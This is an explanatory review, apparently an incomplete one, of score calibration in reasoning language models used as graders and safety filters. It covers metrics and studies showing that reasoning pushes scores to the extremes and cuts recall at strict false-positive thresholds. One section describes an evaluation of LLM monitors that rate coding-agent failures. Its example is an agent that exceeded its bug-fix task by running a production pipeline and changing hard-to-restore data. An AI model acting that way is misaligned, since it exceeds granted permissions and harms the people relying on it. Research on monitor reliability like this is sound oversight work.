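# Score calibration of reasoning models used as graders

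## What does a grader's score mean, and when is it calibrated?

A grader, often called a "judge" or "LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature, is a language model that evaluates a text, an answer or a record of behaviour. Researchers use graders to compare models and steer training, teachers use them to mark student work, and companies use them to screen out unsafe requests. Many graders are now reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer. Ordinary models do the same when prompted to. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibrating LLM Judges* that reasoning graders are spreading because they are more accurate and easier to follow. The reasoning text, or trace, leads to a verdict such as pass or fail, and the user often wants a score as well. These scores tend to cluster near the two ends of the scale. How much that matters depends on what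 the score means and how it is used.

A grader that checks answers for unsupported claims receives a question, some retrieved documents and an answer, and decides whether the documents support the answer. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) gave models this task with two possible verdicts, PASS for a faithful answer and FAIL for one with invented content. To get a score, they placed the start of a fixed output line after the prompt, or after the reasoning trace if there was one. They then took the probabilities that the model assigned to PASS and FAIL as the next word and rescaled the two to add up to 1. A score of 0.7 for FAIL therefore means that FAIL received 70% of the combined probability the model gave to the two words.

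### Three things a number can express

A grader's score between 0 and 1 is most naturally read as the probability that an answer contains an unsupported claim, but it can also express how much of the answer is unsupported. If an answer makes ten claims and five are plainly unsupported, the degree is 0.5, while the probability that it contains at least one unsupported claim is close to 1. A score of 0.5 would be correct as a degree but badly wrong as a probability. Unless the prompt specifies which one the grader should return, nobody can tell whether the score is wrong.

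The number may also be the grader's confidence in its own verdict. If p is the probability of FAIL and the grader picks the likelier verdict, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is always at least 0.5.

| Quantity | Question behind it | Range | What a middle value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of a quality | How well do the documents support the answer? | 0 to 1 | The answer is middling, and the grader may be quite sure of that |
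| Probability of a yes-or-no fact | How likely is it that the answer contains an unsupported claim? | 0 to 1 | Yes and no are about equally likely |
| Confidence in the verdict | How likely is it that this verdict is right? | 0.5 to 1 | At 0.75 the grader is fairly sure; the sign of a coin flip is 0.5, the bottom of the range |

Studies that use LLMs to grade student answers differ in what their scores measure. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, recorded confidence in the grader's verdict. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) converts every signal into the probability that the student is correct. A wrong answer that the grader confidently marks wrong therefore gets a high number in the first study and a low number in the second.

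A model's confidence in the label it chose is easy to convert into a probability of "yes". Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, call this confidence c. The probability of "yes" is c if the model answered yes and 1 − c if it answered no. A "no" with confidence 0.95 becomes 0.05, and a "yes" with confidence 0.55 stays at 0.55. They argue that language models' confidence scores have a bad reputation partly because people skip this step.

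The choice also changes what clustering looks like. In the student-answer study, 86% of the stated and token-based confidences were above 0.8 and fewer than 1% were below 0.2. On a confidence scale, these scores cluster near 1. Converted to the probability that the student is right, they cluster near both 0 and 1. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes the same effect in people. On a scale from "sure A" to "sure B", a person who leans towards high confidence uses both extremes more and the middle less. Reports of "scores near 1" and "scores near 0 and 1" may therefore describe the same behaviour.

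Some papers report uncertainty instead of confidence. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, a 2026 paper on the reliability of single judgements, uses 1 − max(p, 1 − p), which runs from 0 to 0.5, and averages it over a panel of graders. Two graders at 0.95 and 0.05 then have an average uncertainty of only 0.05, although they strongly disagree.

Degrees also have no natural unit. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on thirteen numerical scales and converted all the results to a range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, the average was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5 and 89.9 with a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Neither average is the true one. A probability, in contrast, can be checked against how often the fact turns out to hold.

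### Four ways to get the number

The simplest way to get a grader's confidence is to ask it for a number along with its verdict. Researchers call this stated or verbalized confidence. Even with this method, the result depends on how the number is converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked for a whole number c from 1 to 10 and rescaled it as (c − 1)/9, so a rating of 5 becomes 0.44, which is below the 0.5 chance of guessing a yes-or-no verdict correctly.

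Token probability uses the model's distribution over the next word, as in the PASS and FAIL example. Not every provider gives access to those probabilities. Chegini and colleagues kept the probability of one fixed class. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues kept the probability of whichever verdict the model had written, so their token probabilities are confidences.

A vote share is the fraction of runs that return a given verdict when the grader judges the same item several times with some randomness. If four of five runs return FAIL, the vote share for FAIL is 0.8. The last method uses the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text, instead of its output text. Radharapu and colleagues fitted a linear model, called a probe, to predict from the activations at the judgement's last token whether the verdict was correct.

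### Calibration and discrimination

A grader is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, of the answers it scores 0.7, about 70% should contain an unsupported claim. A grader discriminates well if answers with an unsupported claim get higher scores than answers without one, even if the scores don't match those frequencies.

A grader can be calibrated but unable to tell good answers from bad ones, or the reverse. Suppose that four of eight answers contain an unsupported claim, and that a score is meant to be the probability that an answer contains one. Grader A gives every answer 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, because half of the answers with that score are bad, but it is useless for finding them. Grader B gives 0.02 to each bad answer and 0.01 to each good one. It separates the two groups perfectly, but anyone who reads its scores as probabilities will conclude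 that almost none of the answers are bad. A rule that maps 0.02 to 1 and 0.01 to 0 fixes B completely. No such rule can help A, because it would have to treat all eight answers alike.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The models discriminated almost equally well (0.771 and 0.776 on the AUROC measure, defined below), but one was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206.

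Extreme scores are compatible with calibration. A grader that gives 1 to the four bad answers and 0 to the four good ones has both properties in full. Some papers go further and define calibration by extreme scores. *PRECISE* (2026), which studies relevance judgements in search, describes an ideally calibrated grader as one that scores relevant items close to 1 and irrelevant items close to 0. That describes perfect separation. When the evidence leaves a case open, a calibrated grader has to give a middle score, and a grader that gives an extreme one anyway will sometimes be wrong at full confidence.

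### The standard measures

Most of the usual measures start from a threshold. The user flags every item whose score reaches it and counts the results: true positives (TP, flagged and really positive), false positives (FP, flagged but negative), false negatives (FN, missed) and true negatives (TN). From these counts come:

- True positive rate, or recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
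- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with 894 women with an ovarian tumour. At a threshold of 10%, a risk model flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours, and did not flag 20 malignant and 296 benign ones. Recall is 414/434 = 0.95, the false positive rate is 164/460 = 0.36, precision is 414/578 = 0.72, and F1 is 0.82. F1 leaves out the true negatives, so its value depends on which class the user calls positive. With benign tumours as the positive class, the same counts give an F1 of 0.76.

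AUROC needs no threshold. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals a probability over pairs of items:

AUROC = P(a random positive scores higher than a random negative) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Grader A gets 0.5 because all its scores are tied, and grader B gets 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing every score by 100 doesn't change the value.

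Two other measures use the numerical values. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the n items into bins of similar score and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ over bins of (items in bin / n) × |share of positives in bin − mean score in bin|

For confidence in a verdict, accuracy takes the place of the share of positives. The result depends on how wide the bins are, a weakness that Radharapu and colleagues point out. The Brier score does without bins. With s for the score and y for the outcome, coded 1 or 0:

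Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (s − y)²

With ten equal bins, grader A has an ECE of 0 and grader B has an ECE of 0.485. A also has the better Brier score, 0.25 against 0.48, even though it cannot tell any two answers apart and B sorts them perfectly. Fleming and Lau's decomposition shows why. The Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus resolution, which is how far the share of positives differs from one score level to another. The variance is 0.25 for both graders. A's miscalibration penalty and resolution are both 0. B's resolution of 0.25 cancels the variance, but its miscalibration penalty adds 0.48.

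The measures can also move in different directions when someone improves a model. When the medical team refitted the ovarian model's probabilities to the new patients, ECE improved from 0.091 to 0.017 and the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118. AUROC stayed at 0.911 because refitting did not change the order of the patients. F1 at the 10% threshold dropped from 0.82 to 0.76 because the refitted probabilities were generally higher, which put more benign tumours above the threshold. A change in F1 at a fixed threshold is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the scores.

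### Two measures with one name

AUROC can measure two different things, and researchers seldom specify which one they report. Class AUROC measures how well a grader's scores separate positive items from negative ones, for example whether answers with an unsupported claim get higher scores than answers without one. Correctness AUROC measures how well higher confidence distinguishes the grader's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Psychologists call these type 1 and type 2, and Fleming and Lau explain the difference.

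Class AUROC and correctness AUROC can differ widely on the same scores. For example, suppose a grader scores answers by the probability that they are bad. It gives four bad answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and four good answers 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Of the sixteen pairs of a bad and a good answer, nine are in the right order, six are ties and one is in the wrong order, so class AUROC is 12/16 = 0.75. Six of the eight verdicts are right, but all eight have a confidence of 0.9, so correctness AUROC is 0.5. The scores help find bad answers but don't help find the grader's own mistakes. The search graders in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) come close to this pattern, with more than 95% confidence in their yes-or-no verdicts whether these were right or wrong.

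The medical papers above use "AUROC" for the class version. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) use it for the correctness version. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) is a rare paper that reports both. It computes the class version from confidence ratings by making them positive for one verdict and negative for the other.

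Confusing class AUROC with correctness AUROC leads to serious misreadings. In the student-answer study, the larger models were right about 73 to 78% of the time, and their average correctness AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.66. This means their confidence only weakly indicated which marks were wrong. If read as class AUROC, the same figures would suggest that the models could hardly grade at all.

Correctness AUROC also becomes less reliable as graders improve, because it compares correct answers with errors, and better graders make fewer errors. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) measured it for 33 models on 1,500 exam questions and found values from 0.498 to 0.806. When Cacioli split the questions into six subject areas, half of the results were based on 20 errors or fewer, and some on only two.

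### What people do with graded scores

The simplest use of a grader's scores is ranking items for review. A team that has ten thousand transcripts but time to read only two hundred starts with the highest scores. It needs good class AUROC, especially near the top of the list, and can ignore calibration.

A grader used as an alarm needs a threshold score above which it flags an item. Chegini and colleagues point out that a safety filter that wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests drives users away, and that real systems often have to keep the false positive rate below 1%. With enough labelled examples, the operator can find a threshold that keeps the rate low enough, and then only the order of the scores matters. Without such examples, the operator needs calibrated scores, because the threshold has to come from how many false alarms they will accept for each real catch. An operator who will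 accept nine should flag everything above 0.1, but this works only if one in ten items scored 0.1 is a real catch.

Other users want to know which verdicts to trust. A school, for example, may accept the confident marks and send the doubtful ones to a teacher. Correctness AUROC is the relevant measure for this use.

Graders also pick the best of several answers to one prompt. The scores they use for this are usually degrees of quality, such as the scale from 1 to 9 in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), and they must put answers of similar quality in the right order. Correlation over a whole dataset can overstate how well a grader does this, because a grader can get a good correlation by telling easy prompts from hard ones. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5.2 grader reached a correlation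 of 0.87 over all answers and 0.70 among answers to the same prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.42.

Finally, developers use the scores as rewards in training, so that the model learns to produce answers the grader rates highly. When two answers get the same score, the reward doesn't favour the better one. Radharapu and colleagues add that developers can give less weight to judgements the grader is uncertain about, so that the model has less noise to learn from and fewer of the grader's mistakes to exploit.

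## How do a grader's scores change when it reasons first?

Researchers measure the effect of reasoning by running the same grader on the same items with and without a reasoning trace. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning moved the token probabilities of a two-way verdict to the ends of the scale. Wang and colleagues found that it narrowed the distribution of probabilities a model gives to the scores from 1 to 9. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2026) tested severity scores that newer models write out as numbers. It measured ranking and error rather than the spread of scores, and found that reasoning helped small graders and made almost no difference to the strongest ones.

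### Token probabilities move to the ends of the scale

Chegini and colleagues used six test sets for the hallucination task described above and nine for a safety task, in which the grader decides whether a user's prompt or a model's response is safe. The score is the probability that the answer is unsupported or the text is unsafe.

Five of the eleven graders were ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which the team prompted to reason before giving a verdict. Three were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. These reason by default, so the team switched reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of the output. The other three were Llama models with extra training for the task. The team trained one on safety examples that included reasoning traces, and the other two, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, are existing hallucination detectors.

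When the trained safety model reasoned first, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and even its mistakes had scores near 0 or 1. Without reasoning, a larger share of its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes had more moderate scores. QwQ-32B had no such training but changed in the same direction. The team plotted QwQ-32B's scores as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1 so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2. After reasoning, more of the log-odds were far from 0 in both directions.

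To see when this happens, the researchers cut the trace off after each token, added the start of the verdict line, and read the probability at that point. In one example, a user made a harmless request for the script of a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. Llama-3-8B started with a 9% probability that the request was unsafe. This dropped to zero while the trace described a creative project, then jumped when the trace began to discuss what the request lacked. By the time the trace had mentioned scams and get-rich-quick schemes, the probability was 99%.

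The team then averaged these curves over all false positives, the safe texts and faithful answers that the grader ended up flagging. In every setting they plotted, the average rose through the trace to nearly 1. The rise alone is weak evidence, because a score has to end above 0.5 to count as a false positive. But that threshold doesn't explain why the average rose close to 1 instead of stopping at 0.6 or 0.7.

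Looking only at the false positives made with reasoning also leaves out the mistakes that reasoning corrected. At the default threshold of 0.5, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others, leaving 453 false positives. It tended to flag those 453 with near certainty.

### More accurate verdicts, fewer catches at a strict threshold

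The trained safety model was right 80.6% of the time with reasoning and 76.9% without. At the default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones, which is too many for most products. When the threshold was raised so that at most 1% of safe texts were flagged, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

Recall was also lower with reasoning at false positive rates of 5% (46.0%, versus 62.6% without reasoning) and 0.1% (3.7% versus 19.8%). On two of the nine test sets, HarmBench and XSTest, recall at the 1% rate was zero with reasoning, compared with 21.2% and 78.2%, respectively, without it.

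The conference version of the study (Chegini et al., EACL 2026) gives averages for all the graders. Each cell below shows the percentage with reasoning, then without. "Recall" means recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Grader | Safety: accuracy | Safety: recall | Hallucination: accuracy | Hallucination: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8 / 54.5 | 3.6 / 21.7 | 55.4 / 58.0 | 2.1 / 3.0 |
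| Llama-3-8B | 77.7 / 80.0 | 29.5 / 31.8 | 73.1 / 67.2 | 20.9 / 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 / 78.6 | 21.7 / 33.5 | 79.1 / 75.7 | 28.2 / 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9 / 79.4 | 30.4 / 32.6 | 80.3 / 78.8 | 38.0 / 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8 / 80.5 | 24.1 / 36.1 | 83.8 / 81.7 | 32.6 / 51.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 / 80.4 | 8.1 / 31.7 | 85.8 / 81.4 | 39.2 / 51.8 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 / 81.7 | 16.1 / 39.8 | 85.7 / 83.1 | 53.3 / 54.4 |
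| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 80.2 / 81.9 | 22.3 / 39.9 | 85.0 / 81.4 | 35.0 / 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on safety | 80.6 / 76.9 | 13.8 / 40.0 | | |
| Lynx-8B | | | 83.0 / 71.9 | 35.4 / 46.5 |
| Lynx-70B | | | 86.5 / 76.4 | 52.7 / 55.9 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of the 19 comparisons and lowered recall at the strict threshold in all 19. The drop in recall ranged from 0.9 to 26.2 percentage points and was largest for the trained safety model, the study's main example. Much of that model's gap comes from its training. Before training on safety examples, the same Llama model had recall of 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without, a gap of only 2.3 points. Lynx-8B, which is built on the same base model, improved on it both with and without reasoning.

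Reasoning has a more mixed effect on class AUROC, which covers the whole ranking. It lowered AUROC in seven of nine safety comparisons (from 0.884 to 0.855 for the trained model) and raised it in seven of ten hallucination comparisons (from 0.889 to 0.921 for QwQ-32B). So a grader can rank answers better overall after reasoning and still do worse at the very top of the ranking, where a strict threshold sits.

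CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, is a clear exception to the average. QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers there with reasoning and only 26.6% without, again at a 1% false positive rate. K2-Think, DeepSeek-R1 and the two larger Qwen models also improved, while the smaller models and both Lynx detectors got worse. Confident mistakes reduce recall at a strict threshold less when they are rare, and Chegini and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B made very few false alarms on CovidQA after reasoning. At the default threshold, it flagged 2.4% of the faithful answers, compared with 27.6% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Reasoning cut its recall on PubMedQA from 54.0% to 23.6%.

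"Reasoning Improves Accuracy but Can Hurt Recall" was a preprint that became "Reasoning Improves Accuracy but Hurts Recall" when it appeared at the conference. The CovidQA results fit the preprint's more cautious title better.

Two checks make it unlikely that the result comes from how the team read the probabilities. With Qwen2.5-32B, the raw probabilities of the two verdict words added up to more than 0.99 on average, leaving less than 0.01 for all other words. Changing the verdict words from "Safe" and "Unsafe" to all capitals or all lower case also made little difference. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, recall at the strict threshold was 37% to 41% with reasoning and 50% to 54% without, depending on the capitalization.

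### Stated confidence, and what the team tried as a remedy

The team also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100 next to its safety verdict, and compared that number with the token probability from the same prompt. When the model reasoned first, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 30.6% to 16.8% for token probabilities but rose from 10.0% to 15.5% for stated confidence.

The improvement in stated confidence is uneven. With reasoning, recall rose from 5.2% to 29.0% on a moderation test set from OpenAI and from 0% to 42.3% on XSTest, but it fell from 4.7% to 0% on AegisSafety. On three other sets it was 0% with and without reasoning. The two kinds of score ranked texts in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Chegini and colleagues suggest that stated confidence does badly at strict thresholds because the model uses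 only a few different numbers. For example, if 5% of the safe texts share the top value, no threshold flags just 1% of them.

The recommendation to use token probabilities is therefore strongest for a grader that doesn't reason. With reasoning, token probabilities were barely ahead, at 16.8% against 15.5%. The prompt also mattered when the grader reasoned. QwQ-32B's token probabilities gave a recall of only 8.1% under the main prompt, which didn't ask for a confidence number. Without reasoning, the two prompts gave almost the same result, 31.7% and 30.6%. It is hard to treat the effect as a fixed property of the model when it shrinks this much with a change of wording.

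The team's more successful remedy was to run the grader in both modes and average the two scores with equal weight. For QwQ-32B on hallucinations, the average reached a recall of 58.0%, better than either mode alone (39.2% with reasoning and 51.8% without), and kept the accuracy of the reasoning mode. DeepSeek-R1 improved in the same way, to 55.9%. The run without reasoning adds little compute because it produces only a verdict. The gain mostly disappeared on safety, where the team averaged the two modes of each of the five ordinary models. Compared with turning reasoning off, averaging raised recall by up to 1.3 points for three of the models and lowered it by up to 3.1 points for the other two.

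The team also told graders to answer "unsafe" only if their certainty reached a set level between 60% and 99%. When the graders reasoned first, asking for 90% certainty on ToxicChat raised recall from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Graders without reasoning gained less from the instruction but remained better overall.

In the conference version, Chegini and colleagues tried to make the reasoning less one-sided by having Llama-3-8B list reasons for both verdicts before it decided. On one safety dataset, this raised recall from 15.9% to about 21%, and the order of the two sides made only a slight difference. The same model reached 44.0% without reasoning.

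### Scores from 1 to 9 become narrower

If a grader can give only two verdicts, its score has to move towards 0 or 1 as it becomes more certain. On a scale with more steps, it could become certain of a middle value, and Wang and colleagues measured a case where this can happen.

They asked a grader to rate an answer with a whole number from 1 to 9. Just before it writes the number, the model has a probability for each of the nine. Users normally see only the likeliest one, but the probabilities also have a mean:

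Mean score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)

Suppose a grader gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another answer a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. The answers tie if they are compared by most likely score, which is 7 for both, but the first has the higher mean, 7.4 to 7.1.

This only works if the probabilities are spread out, and reasoning made them less so. The researchers converted the scale to a range of 0 to 1 and measured the spread by its standard deviation. When GPT-4o rated single answers from RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is labelled better, the average standard deviation was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without, or about 0.3 and 0.8 points on the original scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.060 and 0.101. The spread was smaller with reasoning in all twelve comparisons,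 which covered two models, two datasets and three ways of asking.

A grader's score distribution can be narrow without the score being extreme. If GPT-4o is certain that an answer deserves a 6, the standard deviation is near zero and the score is in the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues measured how much less uncertain the grader became about single items, but did not show that scores cluster at 1 and 9. A narrow distribution implies an extreme score only when the grader chooses between two options. The standard deviation is then √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of one option, and it is small only if p is close to 0 or 1. When GPT-4o had to choose the better of two answers, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, so after reasoning almost all the probability was on one answer.

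The team tested whether the lost spread had been useful by checking how often the grader scored the better answer higher, counting a tie as half. The table shows the RewardBench results for graders that rated each answer separately. The results with reasoning are again listed first, followed by those without.

| Grader | Accuracy with the most likely score (%) | Accuracy with the mean score (%) |
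|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 / 84.0 | 87.4 / 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 / 72.2 | 72.7 / 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 / 62.7 | 63.8 / 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 / 66.0 | 64.6 / 75.2 |

Turning reasoning off added 6.5 points on average when the team used the mean, but only 1.4 when they used the most likely score. This is consistent with reasoning removing information that only the mean can use. Much of the mean's advantage comes from ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs and Llama-3.1-8B's on 35%. On those tied pairs, using the mean still identified the better answer 72% and 69% of the time, respectively.

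Reasoning cut the spread of GPT-4o's distributions by more than half, a larger reduction than Llama's, but GPT-4o still ordered the answers nearly as well as before. It lost only 0.6 points on RewardBench and gained 0.4 on MT-Bench, the other dataset. All the large losses came from models with seven or eight billion parameters.

When the graders compared two answers directly, the small models needed the reasoning. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B, a model specialised in grading, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below chance. Wang and colleagues think small models find this comparison so hard that the benefit of reasoning outweighs the lost spread. They tested only one reasoning prompt for each way of asking and one trace per item, so a better prompt or several traces might do better.

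### Severity scores from newer models

Apollo Research's comparison, published in July 2026, covered models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The graders read records of AI coding agents at work and rated how serious a failure was, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). Written descriptions defined points on the scale so that a given score should mean comparable harm across five kinds of failure, such as leaking a password or deleting files without permission.

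The organisation took real coding sessions and had a language model insert failures of a chosen kind and severity. It removed sessions that no longer looked plausible, which left 2,904 records. Sixteen models graded every record twice, once with their built-in reasoning turned off and once with it set to high. The organisation compared the scores with reference labels using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the scores put the records in the right order, and mean absolute error, which measures how many points the scores are off on average.

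Reasoning raised the small models' rank correlation by 0.06 to 0.09. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had correlations of 0.67 to 0.72 and tended to rate failures as less serious than the reference did. Large models changed very little. Opus 4.8's correlation rose by 0.012 and its error fell by 0.12 points. GPT-5.5's error fell by 0.05 points, but its correlation did not improve and each grade cost ten cents more. Claude Sonnet 5 reached a correlation of 0.89 even without reasoning.

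The comparison probably understates the effect of reasoning, because every grader had to write a detailed justification in a fixed structure whether its built-in reasoning was on or off. Apollo Research offers this as a possible reason for the small effect in large models. Reasoning couldn't be turned off completely in two of the Gemini models, so their "off" setting was minimal reasoning. The study therefore mostly compares reasoning plus a written justification with a written justification alone. Chegini and colleagues compared reasoning with a bare verdict, which is a much larger difference.

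Apollo Research doesn't report how many scores were at the ends of the scale, and its rank correlations can't show whether graders used mostly the extremes. If the records were spread evenly over severities 1 to 10, a grader that gave a 1 to everything up to severity 5 and a 10 to everything above would still have a rank correlation of 0.87, close to the 0.90 of the best single grader. The average error is more informative, because this two-score grader would be off by 2 points, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were off by about 1 or less. This suggests that they used the middle of the scale, though the strength of the evidence depends on how the real severities were distributed.

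An example from the study is consistent with this. An agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline and changed data that was hard to restore. The reference severity was 8. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave it a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6, and GPT-5.5 a 7. The graders differed in how much they excused, but most gave a middle score.

Because of such disagreements, averaging the scores of different models worked better than running one model several times. Repeated runs cancel out a model's random variation but not its habitual severity or leniency, which averaging across models partly offsets. Opus 4.8 alone had a correlation of 0.90, which rose to 0.91 with GPT-5.5 and to 0.92 when Gemini 3.1 Pro was also added. Apollo Research selected these combinations because they performed best on this same data, so the figures probably overstate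 the gain. Combining models from the same company helped less. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between some Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

The reference labels also came from language models. Apollo Research ran each record through several models that were told which failure had been inserted, used several rounds of review, and adjusted the procedure until its staff agreed with 99 of 100 labels they checked. A grader can still score well by sharing those models' habits. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other at 0.93, more than any grader agreed with the reference. This matters less when comparing one model with and without reasoning, unless reasoning makes the grader share more of the labeling models' habits.

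The results of the three studies are compatible. Small graders stand to gain the most from reasoning when the task is hard for them, as with the coding records or a direct choice between two answers, and to lose the most when the useful information is in the probabilities behind a quick rating. In the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Apollo Research, strong graders kept nearly the same order with and without reasoning. The large losses at a 1% false positive rate come from token probabilities of a two-way verdict. Apollo Research left that setting for later work, so its results can't show that newer models are free of the problem.

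### Other tests of graders with and without reasoning

Most other comparisons measure only verdicts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models on choosing the better of two RewardBench answers. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat questions and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning questions. On safety questions, accuracy rose only from 84.2% to 87.7%, and a written rubric without reasoning did better, at 95.3%. With reasoning, the model also changed its verdict less often when the researchers swapped the order of the answers or added misleading hints. These gains agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that small models need reasoning for direct comparisons.

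Newer work also finds that reasoning makes graders more accurate at detecting hallucinations. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), graders mark the exact passages that are wrong. Reasoning improved every model the study prompted, raising GPT-5-mini's F1 from 0.425 to 0.498. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B often marked passages in texts that had no errors. Reasoning raised its average score on those texts from 0.13 to 0.67. QwQ-32B's improvement on CovidQA also came from fewer false alarms. *SHAM-Bench* doesn't report the scores needed to tell whether the remaining false alarms were as confident as before.

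Weaker graders also depended more on reasoning in other studies. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether the answer with the higher score also won a direct comparison. When graders had to skip their explanations, Qwen3-30B did 52% worse on the harder questions, while a few top models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference on 84% of 200 pass-or-fail decisions, whether it used about 2,400 tokens of reasoning or 10,400. Its rank correlation was 0.714 with less reasoning and 0.704 with more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from 72% agreement at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest. Both models always reasoned at least a little, so the study doesn't measure the effect of adding reasoning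 to a grader that had none.

Only one of these later studies deals directly with extreme scores. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small Llama model to detect harmful content, once with reasoning traces and once with labels only. F1 was nearly the same, 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na also reports that a reasoning guard's confidence moves towards 0 and 1, and that when few false positives are allowed, it catches far less harmful content than a classifier that reads the text once and outputs only a label. Chegini and colleagues found the same pattern, but Na's classifier is ModernBERT, a different kind of model with a third of the parameters. The difference could come from the architecture as easily as from the reasoning.

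## Why do the scores move to the ends of the scale?

There are four plausible explanations, and all of them can hold for the same grader. The reasoning trace may settle the verdict before the grader gives a score. Training may reward correct verdicts regardless of the grader's confidence. Tendencies unrelated to reasoning may already push scores toward the ends of the scale. Or reasoning may uncover real information about the item, in which case the added certainty is justified and needs no remedy. Otherwise, the remedy depends on the explanation. Repeated runs can recover uncertainty that a single score doesn't show, but only if the verdict still varies between runs.

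### The trace settles the verdict

A language model predicts each word from all the text before it. Without a reasoning trace, the verdict depends on the item and the instructions. After a trace that ends with "the answer invents two dates", the verdict also depends on that sentence, and FAIL is almost the only sensible continuation. In another run on the same item, the trace might have missed the dates and made PASS just as likely. The grader's uncertainty then appears as disagreement between runs instead of a middle score within one run.

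The law of total variance separates the two kinds of doubt. Let V be 1 if the verdict is FAIL and 0 if it is PASS, let T be the trace, and let p(T) be the probability of FAIL after that trace. The overall probability of FAIL is the average of p(T) over all traces the grader might write, called m here. A yes-or-no variable with probability m has variance m − m². Subtracting and adding the average of p(T)² gives:

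Var(V) = (m − E[p(T)²]) + (E[p(T)²] − m²) = E[p(T)(1 − p(T))] + Var(p(T))

E[p(T)(1 − p(T))] is the uncertainty that remains within a run after the grader writes its trace. Var(p(T)) is the uncertainty between runs, or how much the score depends on which trace the grader writes.

Suppose that 7 of 10 traces conclude "fail", after which FAIL has a probability of 0.98, and 3 conclude "pass", after which FAIL has a probability of 0.02. Then:

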